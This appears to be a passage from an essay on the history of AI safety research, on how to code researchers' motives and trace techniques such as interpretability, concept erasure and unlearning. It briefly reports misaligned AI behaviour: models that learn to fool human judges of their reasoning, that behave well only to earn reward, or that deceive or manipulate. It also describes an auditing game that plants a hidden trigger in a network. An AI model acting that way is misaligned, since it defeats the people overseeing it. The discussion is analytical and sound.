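The more revealing passage, near the end, is about training a model by having people judge its behaviour. The judges may miss a problem if discrimination is spread thinly across many answers, or if the model reasons in a way that does harm only in situations that never come up in training. If they could see how the model reached a decision, they could teach it to decide "for the right reasons". Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also warned that a model trained to look good on a display of its decision-making may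 learn to fool the judges.

They ended by saying they hoped interpretability would help people oversee AI and build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". In the acknowledgements they thanked six people, including Amodei and Paul Christiano (another author of the 2016 agenda), for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. The best evidence about motive is in the discussion of future work, the conclusion and the acknowledgements, which a coder in a hurry would skip.

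On the same day, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the article in a post of the same title on Google's research blog. They opened the post with DeepDream's psychedelic images and the small art movement that followed, and presented the new work as part of an effort to answer "one of the most exciting questions in Deep Learning". Someone who read only that opening would think the research was motivated by curiosity. The post and the article probably both described the motivation sincerely, since the article also lists curiosity among its reasons.

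The article had seven authors and lists what each contributed. The work began with demonstrations that Mordvintsev built in 2015. Olah generalised them in early 2017, and he and Arvind Satyanarayan wrote the text, with help from two others. The remarks about safety are therefore good evidence about the people who wrote them, but much weaker evidence about Mordvintsev, especially about his aims in 2015.

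### Was the concern private?

The fullest early account of how Olah linked interpretability to safety came from somebody else. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher writing as evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, reported that Olah had a lot of thoughts on the subject that "haven't really been recorded previously". He listed four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance:

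- **Auditing.** Before releasing a system, its developers look inside it, and start again if it has learned something dangerous. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with a game in which one researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the change without looking at the network's errors.
- **Deliberate design.** People who understand why models work could build them on purpose instead of by trial and error. They would also become more uneasy about what they don't understand, much as someone who has seen engineers analyse one bridge will notice if nobody has analysed the next.
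- **Feedback on process.** Trainers judge how a model reached an answer as well as the answer, like teachers who ask pupils to show their work.
- **Microscope AI.** People study a model to learn what it has discovered about the world, and don't let it act in the world itself.

The concern was only partly private before Hubinger's post, though his remark makes it sound entirely so. He quoted the idea of feedback on process from the 2018 article, which had been in print for twenty months. His post added the auditing game, Olah's ranking and a direct link to artificial general intelligence.

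In a comment under the post, Olah wrote that if the ideas looked novel to people working on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the credit belonged to "a separate intellectual community" around Distill. He traced the microscope idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and its name to Nick Cammarata. Safety researchers may have missed the connection mainly because they were reading other things, which is a more likely explanation than secrecy. Olah also warned that not everyone around Distill would share his views on safety, so we can't assume they shared his motive.

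The post is less useful for dating Olah's motive. Hubinger cautioned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah confirmed that it was a pretty accurate account of his "present views". That is strong evidence of what Olah thought in November 2019, but it doesn't show when he began to think so.

Olah wrote in one comment that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He was answering a reader who had tried to explain why Olah expected to keep making progress, so "optimism" meant confidence that the research would succeed. He was saying that he found even partial answers beautiful enough to keep going, which is compatible with wanting them to make AI safer. Out of context, the comment can sound like an admission that safety was never the point. He added that the question of what goes on inside neural networks had obsessed him for almost seven years, or since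 about the end of 2012, which agrees with what he later told Wiblin.

Olah also said that in 2018 he had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. In his view it had seldom done so by then. He recognised that if it ever did, interpretability would grow faster but would also speed up AI. This helps with the counterfactual test, because if the people building the best models saw little practical value in the work, commercial demand probably doesn't explain why anyone did it in those years. That leaves curiosity, safety or both as the motive, and for the earliest years the evidence favours curiosity.

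### The interviewer's questions

Wiblin opened the more technical of the two interviews, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), by suggesting that Olah had spent the last eight years helping to solve the alignment problem, and then asked how Olah saw that problem. This would date Olah's safety motive to 2013, before DeepDream, but the description is Wiblin's, and Olah neither accepted nor corrected it. Olah replied that he had often been wrong about safety and did not have "a very confident take" on it, and that he would rather study real systems than theorise about how they might go wrong.

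When Wiblin asked what problem the research was meant to solve, Olah returned to the puzzle. If an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do, he said, biologists would fight each other for the right to study it. Olah turned to safety only when Wiblin asked what was wrong with not understanding the networks. He worried about people using systems in high-stakes situations without knowing how they work. Testing covers only the cases someone thought to test, and a system could behave well merely to get a reward, or depend on a bias nobody had noticed.

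Olah then said that wanting to catch unanticipated problems was a big part of his motivation "or how I think studying these systems can make things more safe". He moved from a motive to a theory of impact. This is common in conversation and usually harmless, but a coder who has to separate the two can't tell which he meant.

The order of these answers might suggest that safety was an afterthought that Wiblin drew out of him. The other interview points the other way. There Wiblin asked simply what Olah was working on and why it was important, and Olah said that he cared about the question "for safety reasons" and also because he just wanted to understand it. (Wiblin had mentioned safety twice while introducing him, so even this answer was not entirely unprompted.)

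Olah also had some reason to stress safety, because Anthropic had 17 employees and was hiring, and many of the podcast's listeners were the sort of people it wanted to hire. This makes his statements about safety a little less convincing. It also lends weight to what he said about curiosity and uncertainty, since that didn't help the company recruit.

A later account can also be wrong even when everyone is honest. In his introduction, Wiblin said that Olah had spent four years at Google Brain, while Olah thought it was five or perhaps six. Wiblin also said that Olah had helped to found Distill in 2018, although in 2016 Distill had already published an article that Olah co-wrote. Anyone can check these small errors, but it is much harder to check what somebody was hoping for in 2015. A person who has spent years explaining their work as safety research may come to remember safety as their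 original aim.

### Several motives at once

In the interviews, Olah also described a motive other than safety or curiosity. He imagined a future in which neural networks are safe but people live happily in a world they no longer understand, and he found it sad. He studied networks partly to avoid that future. Since he supposed the networks to be safe, he evidently didn't regard this as a safety concern, though someone with a very broad idea of harm might.

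If a partial motive is enough, Olah's work in 2021 was safety-motivated in both the broad and the narrow sense, because he was worried about bias and about models that deceive or manipulate people. If safety had to be the main motive, nobody could say with confidence whether his work qualifies. Olah himself may not know, since people rarely have to find out which of their reasons would have been enough alone.

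Sometimes a motive affects how people do research more than whether they do it. Olah criticised the common approach of guessing what a network contains and then looking for it, because the most worrying problems may be ones that nobody has guessed. His example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. About 5% of its last layer turned out to deal with geography, which he said he would never have predicted. He and his colleagues also found units related to almost every characteristic that American law protects from discrimination, including pregnancy and disability, which made him think people checking for bias should look well beyond race and gender. Someone motivated by curiosity might explore a network in the same open-ended way, so readers can't infer the motive from the method, but safety gave Olah an extra reason to insist on open-ended exploration.

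Olah's account of how his research could make AI safer also became much more detailed, though the question he was trying to answer had hardly changed since 2012. In 2018 he and his co-authors sketched one way interpretability could make AI safer, and a year later Hubinger listed four. By 2021 Olah could say what would remain useful if the most ambitious version of the research failed. Researchers who could not understand a whole system might still understand one dangerous ability, such as manipulation. Failing that, they might catch some problems before release, or at least show society how common such problems were.

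### Researchers who have said less

Others had looked inside image-recognition networks before Olah. For the 2018 article, he and his co-authors drew on work from 2013 to 2015 by Zeiler and Fergus, by Simonyan and colleagues, and by Yosinski and colleagues, as well as on 2017 papers by Bau's and Kim's teams. Olah's testimony is evidence only about his own motives, so it doesn't show that these other researchers were motivated by curiosity rather than safety.

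Small connections also don't show whether a researcher was motivated by safety. Rob Fergus was also an author of "Intriguing properties of neural networks", which gave no safety reason, but people can have different purposes in different projects. Jason Yosinski commented on the 2018 article before it appeared, but someone can improve a draft without sharing the hopes for aligned AI expressed in it. Olah recalled that Matthew Zeiler did a little work in the area and then more or less stopped, but didn't give Zeiler's reasons. David Bau has written in defence of curiosity, but only in 2025, eight years after the paper that Olah's team used.

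Without direct evidence of what these researchers wanted at the time, a coder should enter "unknown". Entering "no safety motive" instead would treat missing information as evidence and inflate the count of unforeseen payoffs.

Some researchers' motives are also better documented than others'. Olah's are well documented partly because people interested in safety wanted to hear from him. Wiblin's interviews with him were his first podcasts, and a survey had shown that he was among the people the show's subscribers followed most. A researcher who studied networks purely out of curiosity is less likely to get such an invitation. A historian who relies on these interviews will therefore tend to overestimate how common safety motives are. Assuming that researchers who never discussed their motives had no safety motive would lead to an underestimate.

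### A technique or a community?

Since few researchers have explained themselves at such length, a coder might look for a shortcut. One candidate is the label "mechanistic interpretability", which many people associate with AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use it in four different ways:

| Meaning | Research that qualifies | What it suggests about motive |
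|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds cause and effect inside a model | Nothing |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | Nothing |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | A safety motive is more likely |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Nothing |

Research on induction heads, which help language models continue a pattern, fits the narrow technical meaning. If a text runs "ABABA", one part of the model finds an earlier "A" and another copies what came after it, so the model predicts "B". This kind of explanation identifies parts of the model that cause the answer, and it would be the same whether the researcher was motivated by fear of a catastrophe or by curiosity.

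The label began as a technical term. Olah coined it and first used it publicly in a series of articles that he and his colleagues at OpenAI started in 2020. He has since said he wanted to distinguish their work from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an answer and which other researchers increasingly distrusted. In the 2021 interview he still used the label to mean understanding a network as a mechanism.

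The term "mechanistic interpretability" acquired its cultural meaning when this research moved from images to language. Language researchers had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016, and their first dedicated workshop, in 2018, was immediately popular. Newcomers from AI safety, persuaded by philosophical arguments that interpretability was important, then formed a separate community that had little contact with the older one. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the term, in its cultural sense, describes a paper's authors "rather than their methods or objectives". They assign a paper to one of the two communities based on how its lead authors entered the field and whom they are close to.

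That comes nearer to a test of motive than either technical meaning does, but it can go wrong in both directions. People who came to the field through safety may stay because they enjoy it. And Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and social pressure now encourage researchers from the older community to adopt the label, which makes it a worse guide to motive each year. (Both of them had published in the older tradition, and they complain that the newcomers often reinvent its methods, so theirs is also testimony from people with a stake in the story.)

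The label can also mislead historians about the order of events. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022. Yet Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors, a method the community uses, to earlier research on word meanings. Researchers steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity, which changes its behaviour. A decade earlier, language researchers had found that they could do arithmetic with the lists of numbers that represent words. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Anyone who starts the history in 2021 will credit a safety-focused community with an idea that other people had first. Whether steering counts as an unforeseen payoff of the earlier research depends on what those researchers wanted, which Saphra and Wiegreffe did not set out to establish.

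The two communities have recently begun to mix. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, as well as academics from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv universities. One of the academics is Bau, who published his defence of curiosity in the same year. A coder could classify him as a safety researcher from the paper's author list or as curiosity-driven from his essay's title, and either label would be partly right because his laboratory does both kinds of research.

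## Where a technique came from: the case of fairness and privacy research

A technique's origin is easier to check than the motives of the people who worked on it. Researchers usually cite the methods they build on, so a historian can trace a safety paper's citations back. If they lead to people who were working on something else, the technique may be an unforeseen benefit of that earlier work. Fairness and privacy research offers three techniques to trace this way: finding the parts of a language model that cause a behaviour, erasing a concept from a model's internal representations, and making a model forget what it has learned.

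### From gender bias to stored facts

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "she" 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the parts of a model that cause such differences.

Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from the study of medical treatments, where it separates a drug's direct effect from its indirect effects. For example, if a drug gives patients a headache and they take aspirin for it, the drug has an indirect effect when the aspirin also affects their illness. In the experiment, a single unit inside the model took the place of the aspirin. Vig and colleagues first replaced "nurse" with "man", which raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. Then they put "nurse" back but set one unit to the value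 it had taken for "man". Any change in the ratio was that unit's indirect effect.

The researchers ran the same kind of test on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. On two sets of test sentences, changing 4% to 8% of the heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

Vig and colleagues call gender bias a major concern, but their first stated purpose is to find a better way of interpreting models. They describe bias as a case study and say the method would work for other behaviour. So even here a coder has to decide whether the paper is fairness research that produced an interpretability method or interpretability research with a fairness example.

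Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to find where a model stores facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, they recorded the model's internal activity as it answered "Seattle".
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model would probably get the answer wrong.
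- In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one piece of the activity they had recorded.

The indirect effect of that piece is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single piece, in a middle layer at the last part of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points.

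Meng and colleagues tested whether facts were stored in the middle layers by trying to change one fact. They treated part of a layer as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers representing the subject (the key, *k*) retrieves another representing the stored information about it (the value, *v*). If *W* is the layer's table of weights, then *Wk* ≈ *v*. They calculated a new value that would make the model output "Paris", then changed *W* so that the same key retrieved it, disturbing other facts as little as possible.

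Meng and colleagues' method clearly descends from the work of Vig and colleagues, whom they credit with showing that mediation analysis suits this kind of problem. Yonatan Belinkov is an author of both papers. It is less clear whether Meng and colleagues' paper is safety research. They set out to learn how models store facts. They hope the work will make models more transparent and reduce the energy needed to correct errors, and they warn that someone could use it to insert misinformation. The link to narrow safety is in the acknowledgements, where three of the four authors report an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Two of them also had money from DARPA, the American military's research agency. In their 2020 paper, Vig and colleagues acknowledge a Siebel Fellowship and a Harvard initiative on mind, brain and behaviour.

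*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the tracing and editing methods to Mamba, a language model with a different design. It also cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the places tracing identifies are not always the best places to edit. This weakens the original argument by Meng and colleagues, who took a match between the two as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored.

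### From gender to other concepts

Word embeddings represent words as vectors, and some directions in the vector space correspond to concepts such as gender. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes by finding directions such as the one between "she" and "he" and setting the components of gender-neutral words along those directions to zero. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues called this work seminal but objected that a person has to choose the directions.

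They instead learn the directions from the data. They train a linear classifier, a very simple model, to predict gender from a word's list of numbers, then flatten the space along the directions the classifier relied on. If *W* is the classifier and *x* is a word's list of numbers, they find a projection *P* such that *W*(*Px*) = 0 for every *x*. A new classifier can usually still find traces of gender in other directions, so they repeat these steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

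At the start, a linear classifier perfectly separated male-biased from female-biased words. After 35 rounds, it was 49.3% accurate. A small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns, was still 85% accurate.

Ravfogel and colleagues present their method as a general way to remove information. Some of their examples are unrelated to harm, such as a representation that ignores a verb's tense. But they tested the method on bias and fairness, they mention decisions about hiring and loans, and they warn that trusting the method too readily could harm people. If discrimination counts as a harm, they state a broad safety motive as well as a technical one.

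*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single calculation. Its idea of "guarding" a concept comes from earlier work by Ravfogel, who is also a co-author. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept exactly when every group has the same average list of numbers, and they derived the smallest change that makes those averages equal.

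LEACE does much less damage than the older method. When used to remove information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one model, the older method removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left traces, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. In a test on short biographies, erasing gender reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions by only two percentage points, from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of the gap between its success with women and with men fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

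Belrose and colleagues give fairness and interpretability as their reasons for the work. For interpretability, they erased part-of-speech information from every layer of language models to see how much the models depended on it. One model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions made no difference. They also suggest that developers might one day train networks under "conceptual constraints", though the networks might still learn to encode the concept in a more complicated way. They didn't propose a safety use for such constraints, though one is easy to imagine.

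Recent work on the technique has stayed close to fairness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main tool for removing sensitive attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed that a method can hide gender across a whole dataset but leave it visible within a group such as nurses, and the paper addresses this weakness. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) puts LEACE and the 2020 method in a common mathematical framework. Neither paper is evidence of a benefit to narrow safety.

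### From personal data to weapons

In 2014 the European Union's highest court affirmed a "right to be forgotten". By that October Google had removed more than 170,000 links to comply, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. Deleting a record is harder when a company has already trained a model on it, because the model may retain information from it and retraining without the record is slow.

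In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) proposed a shortcut for forgetting data, based on their observation that most learning systems can take a form that allows small updates. For instance, a spam filter that works from word counts can forget a message if someone subtracts that message's words from the counts.

They gave several reasons for wanting unlearning, including privacy. They also described an attacker who plants false examples in the training data of a system that watches for unusual activity. The system has to forget those examples before it is secure again. In a later book chapter, Cao again discussed polluted training data alongside private data. So unlearning had a security purpose from the beginning, and a coder might accept that as a broad safety motive even without counting privacy.

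Nine years later, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied unlearning to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked about knowledge close to the hazardous material or leading up to it, so as not to publish anything dangerous. A model that has unlearned successfully should do badly on these questions and as well as before on others. Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can still trick a model into revealing hazardous knowledge unless that knowledge has been removed.

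Li and colleagues' stated motive is plainly safety. They write about biological weapons and attacks on power grids, and several of them, including Li, worked at the Center for AI Safety. They cite Cao and Yang, and say that unlearning first gained traction because of privacy concerns and regulation. That may be why it became popular, but a historian who relied on this account would miss the security reason in Cao and Yang's original paper.

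Li and colleagues' method, CUT, draws little on Cao and Yang's. CUT trains a model on hazardous text to move its internal activity in a chosen direction, while keeping its activity on harmless text close to the original. Li and colleagues took this idea from representation engineering, which controls models through their internal activity. They wanted to remove a whole area of knowledge without needing every document the model had learned it from, whereas Cao and Yang wanted to remove particular records, which they could identify.

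Researchers still use the WMDP questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that lowers scores on the biology and computer security questions more than RMU, which Li's team developed after CUT, and preserves general knowledge slightly better. The tests used two small models, so they don't show how well the method would work on the leading models of 2026.

### What a citation can establish

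Li and colleagues cite all three lines of work in their short review of unlearning: Cao and Yang for the origin, Meng and colleagues for removing facts, and Belrose and colleagues for erasing gender. Counting each citation as a payoff for safety would be misleading, because Li and colleagues mention the fact-editing and gender-erasing methods mainly to point out that nobody had shown either could remove a whole field of dangerous knowledge.

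A historian therefore has to check what authors took from the work they cite. Meng and colleagues adapted a method from Vig and colleagues. Belrose and colleagues took a definition and improved on the method that went with it. Li and colleagues took a problem and its name from Cao and Yang. All three are cases of descent, but only the first two support the claim that safety or interpretability researchers inherited a working technique.

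Resemblance is weaker evidence of a technique's origin than citation. The 2026 unlearning method relies on projection onto a null space, the same operation that Ravfogel and colleagues used to remove gender information. But that operation is standard linear algebra, and Ravfogel and colleagues mention a 2017 privacy method that used null spaces for a different purpose.

How far back a historian traces a technique also matters. Vig and colleagues took mediation analysis from a 2001 paper by Judea Pearl, and Meng and colleagues trace their lookup table to research on memory from 1972. Nearly every safety technique draws on earlier work, if only mathematics, by people who were not thinking about AI safety. An unforeseen benefit is more interesting when the later researchers would have struggled without the earlier work.

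We can't tell from citations whether safety researchers would have struggled without this work, but the papers contain some clues. When Vig and colleagues published, at least three other groups had begun to intervene on language models to find out what caused the models' behaviour, and one of those groups was studying grammar. Belrose and colleagues showed that three earlier erasure methods, with suitable settings, already met their condition for hiding a concept from linear classifiers. Since others were close to the same ideas, safety researchers would probably have had something similar before long.

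Working on fairness may still have saved time for the researchers who developed the technique. Gender bias was convenient to study because "he" and "she" are single words whose probabilities are easy to compare, and because other researchers had already collected labelled biographies and lists of professions. It is hard to think of a safety problem in 2020 that was as easy to measure.

None of this shows what the earlier researchers wanted. When a safety paper cites Ravfogel, Ravfogel may have hoped for exactly that use or may never have thought of it.

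### Whether preventing unfairness is a safety motive

Suppose fairness researchers wanted only to prevent discrimination. Whether the later uses of their techniques were unforeseen benefits for safety then depends on whether discrimination was already a safety problem.

Critch and Krueger divide present-day problems into safety problems and ethical problems. Safety problems include the danger that a self-driving car will kill someone. Solutions to these problems could help prevent human extinction if they still work on much more powerful systems, but could create false confidence if they don't. Ethical problems include fairness, accountability and transparency. As AI gains influence, these could become matters of survival because of how societies govern powerful technology. They compare AI to human institutions, which can endanger the public when people run them unethically or unwisely.

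This argument is about relevance and doesn't address motive. Under their scheme, someone who worked on fairness in 2020 was doing ethics and usually would not have foreseen any benefit to human survival.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated ten areas by how much new contributions would help prevent an extinction-scale catastrophe, and called the scores entirely subjective.

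| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people responsible for what systems do | 8 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for group decisions | 7 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair | 6 |
| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 6 |
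| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems doing damage while they pursue a task | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of agents and their decisions | 3 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems that affect one another | 2 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Make systems cope with unfamiliar conditions | 1 |
| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 1 |

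Critch rates fairness research as more useful than work on side effects and unfamiliar conditions, two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Fairness also scores far above preference learning, which many people take up because they want AI to do what its users intend. Critch thought progress on preferences and robustness would mostly help companies release products sooner. But Critch also remarked that most fairness research "has not been done with existential safety in mind". If the ratings are roughly right, a safety motive is a poor guide to usefulness, as people who defend undirected research would expect.

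The reasons behind the score for fairness concern the research's influence on people and companies, not its techniques. Critch hoped that fairness research would get computer scientists to think about values that serve a whole society and make them more aware of the social effects of their inventions. It might also make people less willing to let a small group put everyone at risk without asking them. By showing that companies can meet a demand for fair systems, researchers would also make it harder for companies to call such demands unreasonable. Citation tracing would miss these benefits because researchers don't cite papers for changing a profession's habits.

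In the comments, other safety researchers disputed the ratings. Paul Christiano argued that alignment research reduces the danger directly, because systems are less likely to do something nobody wants if developers can better control what they are trying to do. Daniel Filan objected to the assumption that public demands on AI companies are generally good, since established firms can capture regulators and use the rules against newcomers. Filan's objection seems fair against the argument about meeting demands. It is weaker against another argument, which Critch made in reply to Christiano, that people will fight over powerful systems unless they can see that the systems are fair.

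Critch used "safety" in its everyday sense, which covers both self-driving cars and superintelligent machines. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes a podcast interview in which Critch complained of often hearing that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety". Critch thought the word usually meant preventing acute harms, which happen at a particular time and place. A leak of medical records fits that meaning fairly well, but discrimination fits it badly because the harm may be spread over thousands of decisions that each look reasonable.

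Some people who work on present harms don't want to join the safety agenda. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, questioned whether this risk belonged among humanity's most urgent problems. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote a well-known textbook on fairness in machine learning. An essay in Noema argued that attention to a rogue superintelligence could do harm by distracting regulators and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. It added that work on these problems could also reduce the long-term danger.

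These objections to putting narrow safety first are compatible with calling discrimination a safety problem in the broad sense. But a fairness researcher who associates the word "safety" with the statement about extinction may refuse the label, even though their work aims to prevent harm from AI. Others have accepted the connection, including Bohdal, Barez and colleagues (2023), who published a paper on unfair predictions in the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risks.

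Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would make much of this research safety-motivated, whatever the researchers call it, because the researchers wanted to prevent a harm from AI. Under that definition, one safety technique led to another when unlearning was used against weapons. Critch and Krueger's scheme treats fairness research as ethics and its safety uses as a side benefit. A coder can put off choosing between the two by first recording the harm that the researchers named, such as unfair hiring or the exposure of personal data, and deciding later which harms to count.

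## Labels applied by others: databases, classifiers, employers and funders

People who measure the field of AI safety label hundreds or thousands of papers, often from a title and an abstract, because they can't interview every researcher or trace the origin of every method. A historian can use these labels, but should first find out what each labeller was trying to determine, since it was seldom motive alone.

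### A database for donors

Riedel and Deibel built the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* mainly to help donors judge organisations by their research. It covered about 930 items when they released it in December 2020. To qualify, a paper had to be "directly motivated by" the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well, and it had to contribute something substantive to meeting that challenge.

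They asked about motive partly to keep the list manageable, since far too many papers are relevant to safety. For example, they wanted to exclude research on adversarial examples, which they attributed to an interest in AI capabilities and near-term safety. That roughly fits the reasons given by the first researchers to study them.

Riedel and Deibel admitted that judging motive is subjective. In the same criterion, they added a counterfactual test that excluded any paper its authors would probably have written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. They tagged papers that were still doubtful after a first look as "AmbiguousSafety" to revisit later, and invited safety researchers to go through a batch of them and suggest labels.

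Riedel and Deibel used another tag, "NotSafety", for papers they found in other people's reviews and reading lists but rejected. These are probably the place to start looking for unforeseen payoffs, because somebody had thought each of them worth listing alongside safety research even though it didn't meet Riedel and Deibel's criteria. Some were rejected for more mundane reasons, such as being newspaper articles. The accepted papers are a poor place to look, because the counterfactual test was designed to remove research that would have happened without any concern about safety.

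The database also gives a rough idea of how much safety research came from outside the organisations known for it. Riedel and Deibel tracked 17 organisations that focused at least partly on the safety of transformative AI, including DeepMind and OpenAI. They linked a paper to an organisation if the authors listed it as their employer or thanked it for funding.

| Technical safety papers | 2019 | 2020 |
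|---|---|---|
| Linked to one of the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Not linked to any of them | 19 | 32 |
| Total | 92 | 82 |

The share from outside rose from 21% to 39%, but this is weak evidence that safety research was spreading. Riedel and Deibel asked the organisations for lists of their papers, and nearly all of them replied. They could not do this for everyone else, so they found outside papers mostly through the references in review articles, and probably undercounted them in both years. The organisations' own lists for 2020 were probably incomplete too, because staff had not yet reported their latest papers. With blog posts and other web pages included, the overall total rose from 125 items to 161 instead of falling. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from it.

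### Similar papers with different labels

On the day of the release, Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that the database included AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for making image classifiers more robust, but left out a test of how well classifiers cope with corrupted images. Hendrycks was the first author of both papers, and the omitted one had four times as many citations. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind. The database also left out well-known papers by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen, from Zico Kolter's group, on proving that a model is robust. Steinhardt worried that this bias would hurt junior PhD students most.

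Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones. If anything, it favoured small organisations, since they tended to answer emails. Riedel added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next review for being too concerned with the near term. Steinhardt answered that about half of DeepMind's papers would then have to be dropped too, because they were on almost identical topics and some even followed up Wong's paper. Riedel agreed that most of those should be dropped.

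So the person who applied the labels acknowledged that similar papers had received different ones, partly because of affiliation. But affiliation didn't decide every label. Riedel and Deibel accepted a 2020 DeepMind blog post about systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions and rejected another DeepMind post from that year about giving language models a longer memory.

Steinhardt also thought that judging motive instead of results encouraged this kind of bias, because a labeller who can't see a motive will rely on an organisation's reputation. Steinhardt's example was verification, which means proving that a model will behave correctly for a range of inputs. If a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its concern about catastrophe, had worked on verification and the rest of the field had ignored them, Steinhardt expected that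 their papers would reliably have got into the database. In reality, Wong and Kolter, and separately Aditi Raghunathan with Steinhardt and others, had found approaches that many researchers then built on. It seemed perverse to Steinhardt to leave out this more successful work.

Steinhardt suggested including at least the early papers that had started a productive line of research relevant to transformative AI, and named the first papers on adversarial examples by Szegedy and Goodfellow. (Steinhardt had an interest in the answer, and said so.)

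To be consistent, Riedel said that the imaginary MIRI papers should be excluded too. But Riedel admitted that MIRI would probably have explained the papers' connection to transformative AI. This would have made the connection easier to see, or fooled a non-expert into thinking it was stronger than it was.

Riedel liked the idea of judging results and thought an ideal database would do it, but it was too much work. Riedel had read the abstracts of the verification papers and, as a layman in the field, could not tell they were notable. Citation counts wouldn't show whether they were, because what mattered was whether safety researchers were citing them. The database was a side project, and in comments on another copy of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel named classifying papers and dealing with each author as its two laborious parts.

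That is a fair defence of a shortcut in a large database. A historian who studies a few dozen discoveries has time to do without the shortcut, but shouldn't use Steinhardt's rule as a test of motive either. If a useful result is enough to make a paper safety research, then every paper with an unforeseen safety benefit becomes safety research once someone notices the benefit, and the historian can no longer count unforeseen benefits. The historian should therefore record motive and usefulness in separate columns.

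The exchange also showed a change in what Riedel meant by "motivated". The first of the published criteria, on motive, applies the word to people, ending with the hope of supporting "researchers who are motivated by TAI safety". In a later comment, Riedel tied the word first to a topic's chance of leading to safety results, and then to papers that safety researchers would especially want to read and safety donors would want to fund.

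These meanings give different answers for "Intriguing properties of neural networks", the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. The paper gives no safety reason for the work. It was hard to say in 2013 whether the topic was likely to lead to safety results, and much easier by 2020. Safety researchers wanted to read it. The database's tags don't record which meaning lay behind a label, so "NotSafety" alone is not good evidence that an author had no safety motive.

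### Asking other people to apply the criteria

Riedel's labels soon became a test for language models. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) collected 11 tasks in which someone had a practical need to sort a lot of text into categories, such as spotting complaints on Twitter. One task was to decide whether a paper was research on the safety of transformative AI. Riedel was a co-author, and the two lead authors worked at Ought, one of the 17 organisations in the database.

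A model received the database's criteria and 50 labelled examples, then had to label 1,639 more papers. For comparison, Alex and colleagues gave the same criteria and examples to crowdworkers, who labelled a random 100 of the papers. Five crowdworkers labelled each paper, and the most common answer counted.

The score was F1, which combines two ways of being right about a label. Precision (*P*) is the share of the papers given the label that deserved it, and recall (*R*) is the share of the deserving papers that received it. Then

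F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

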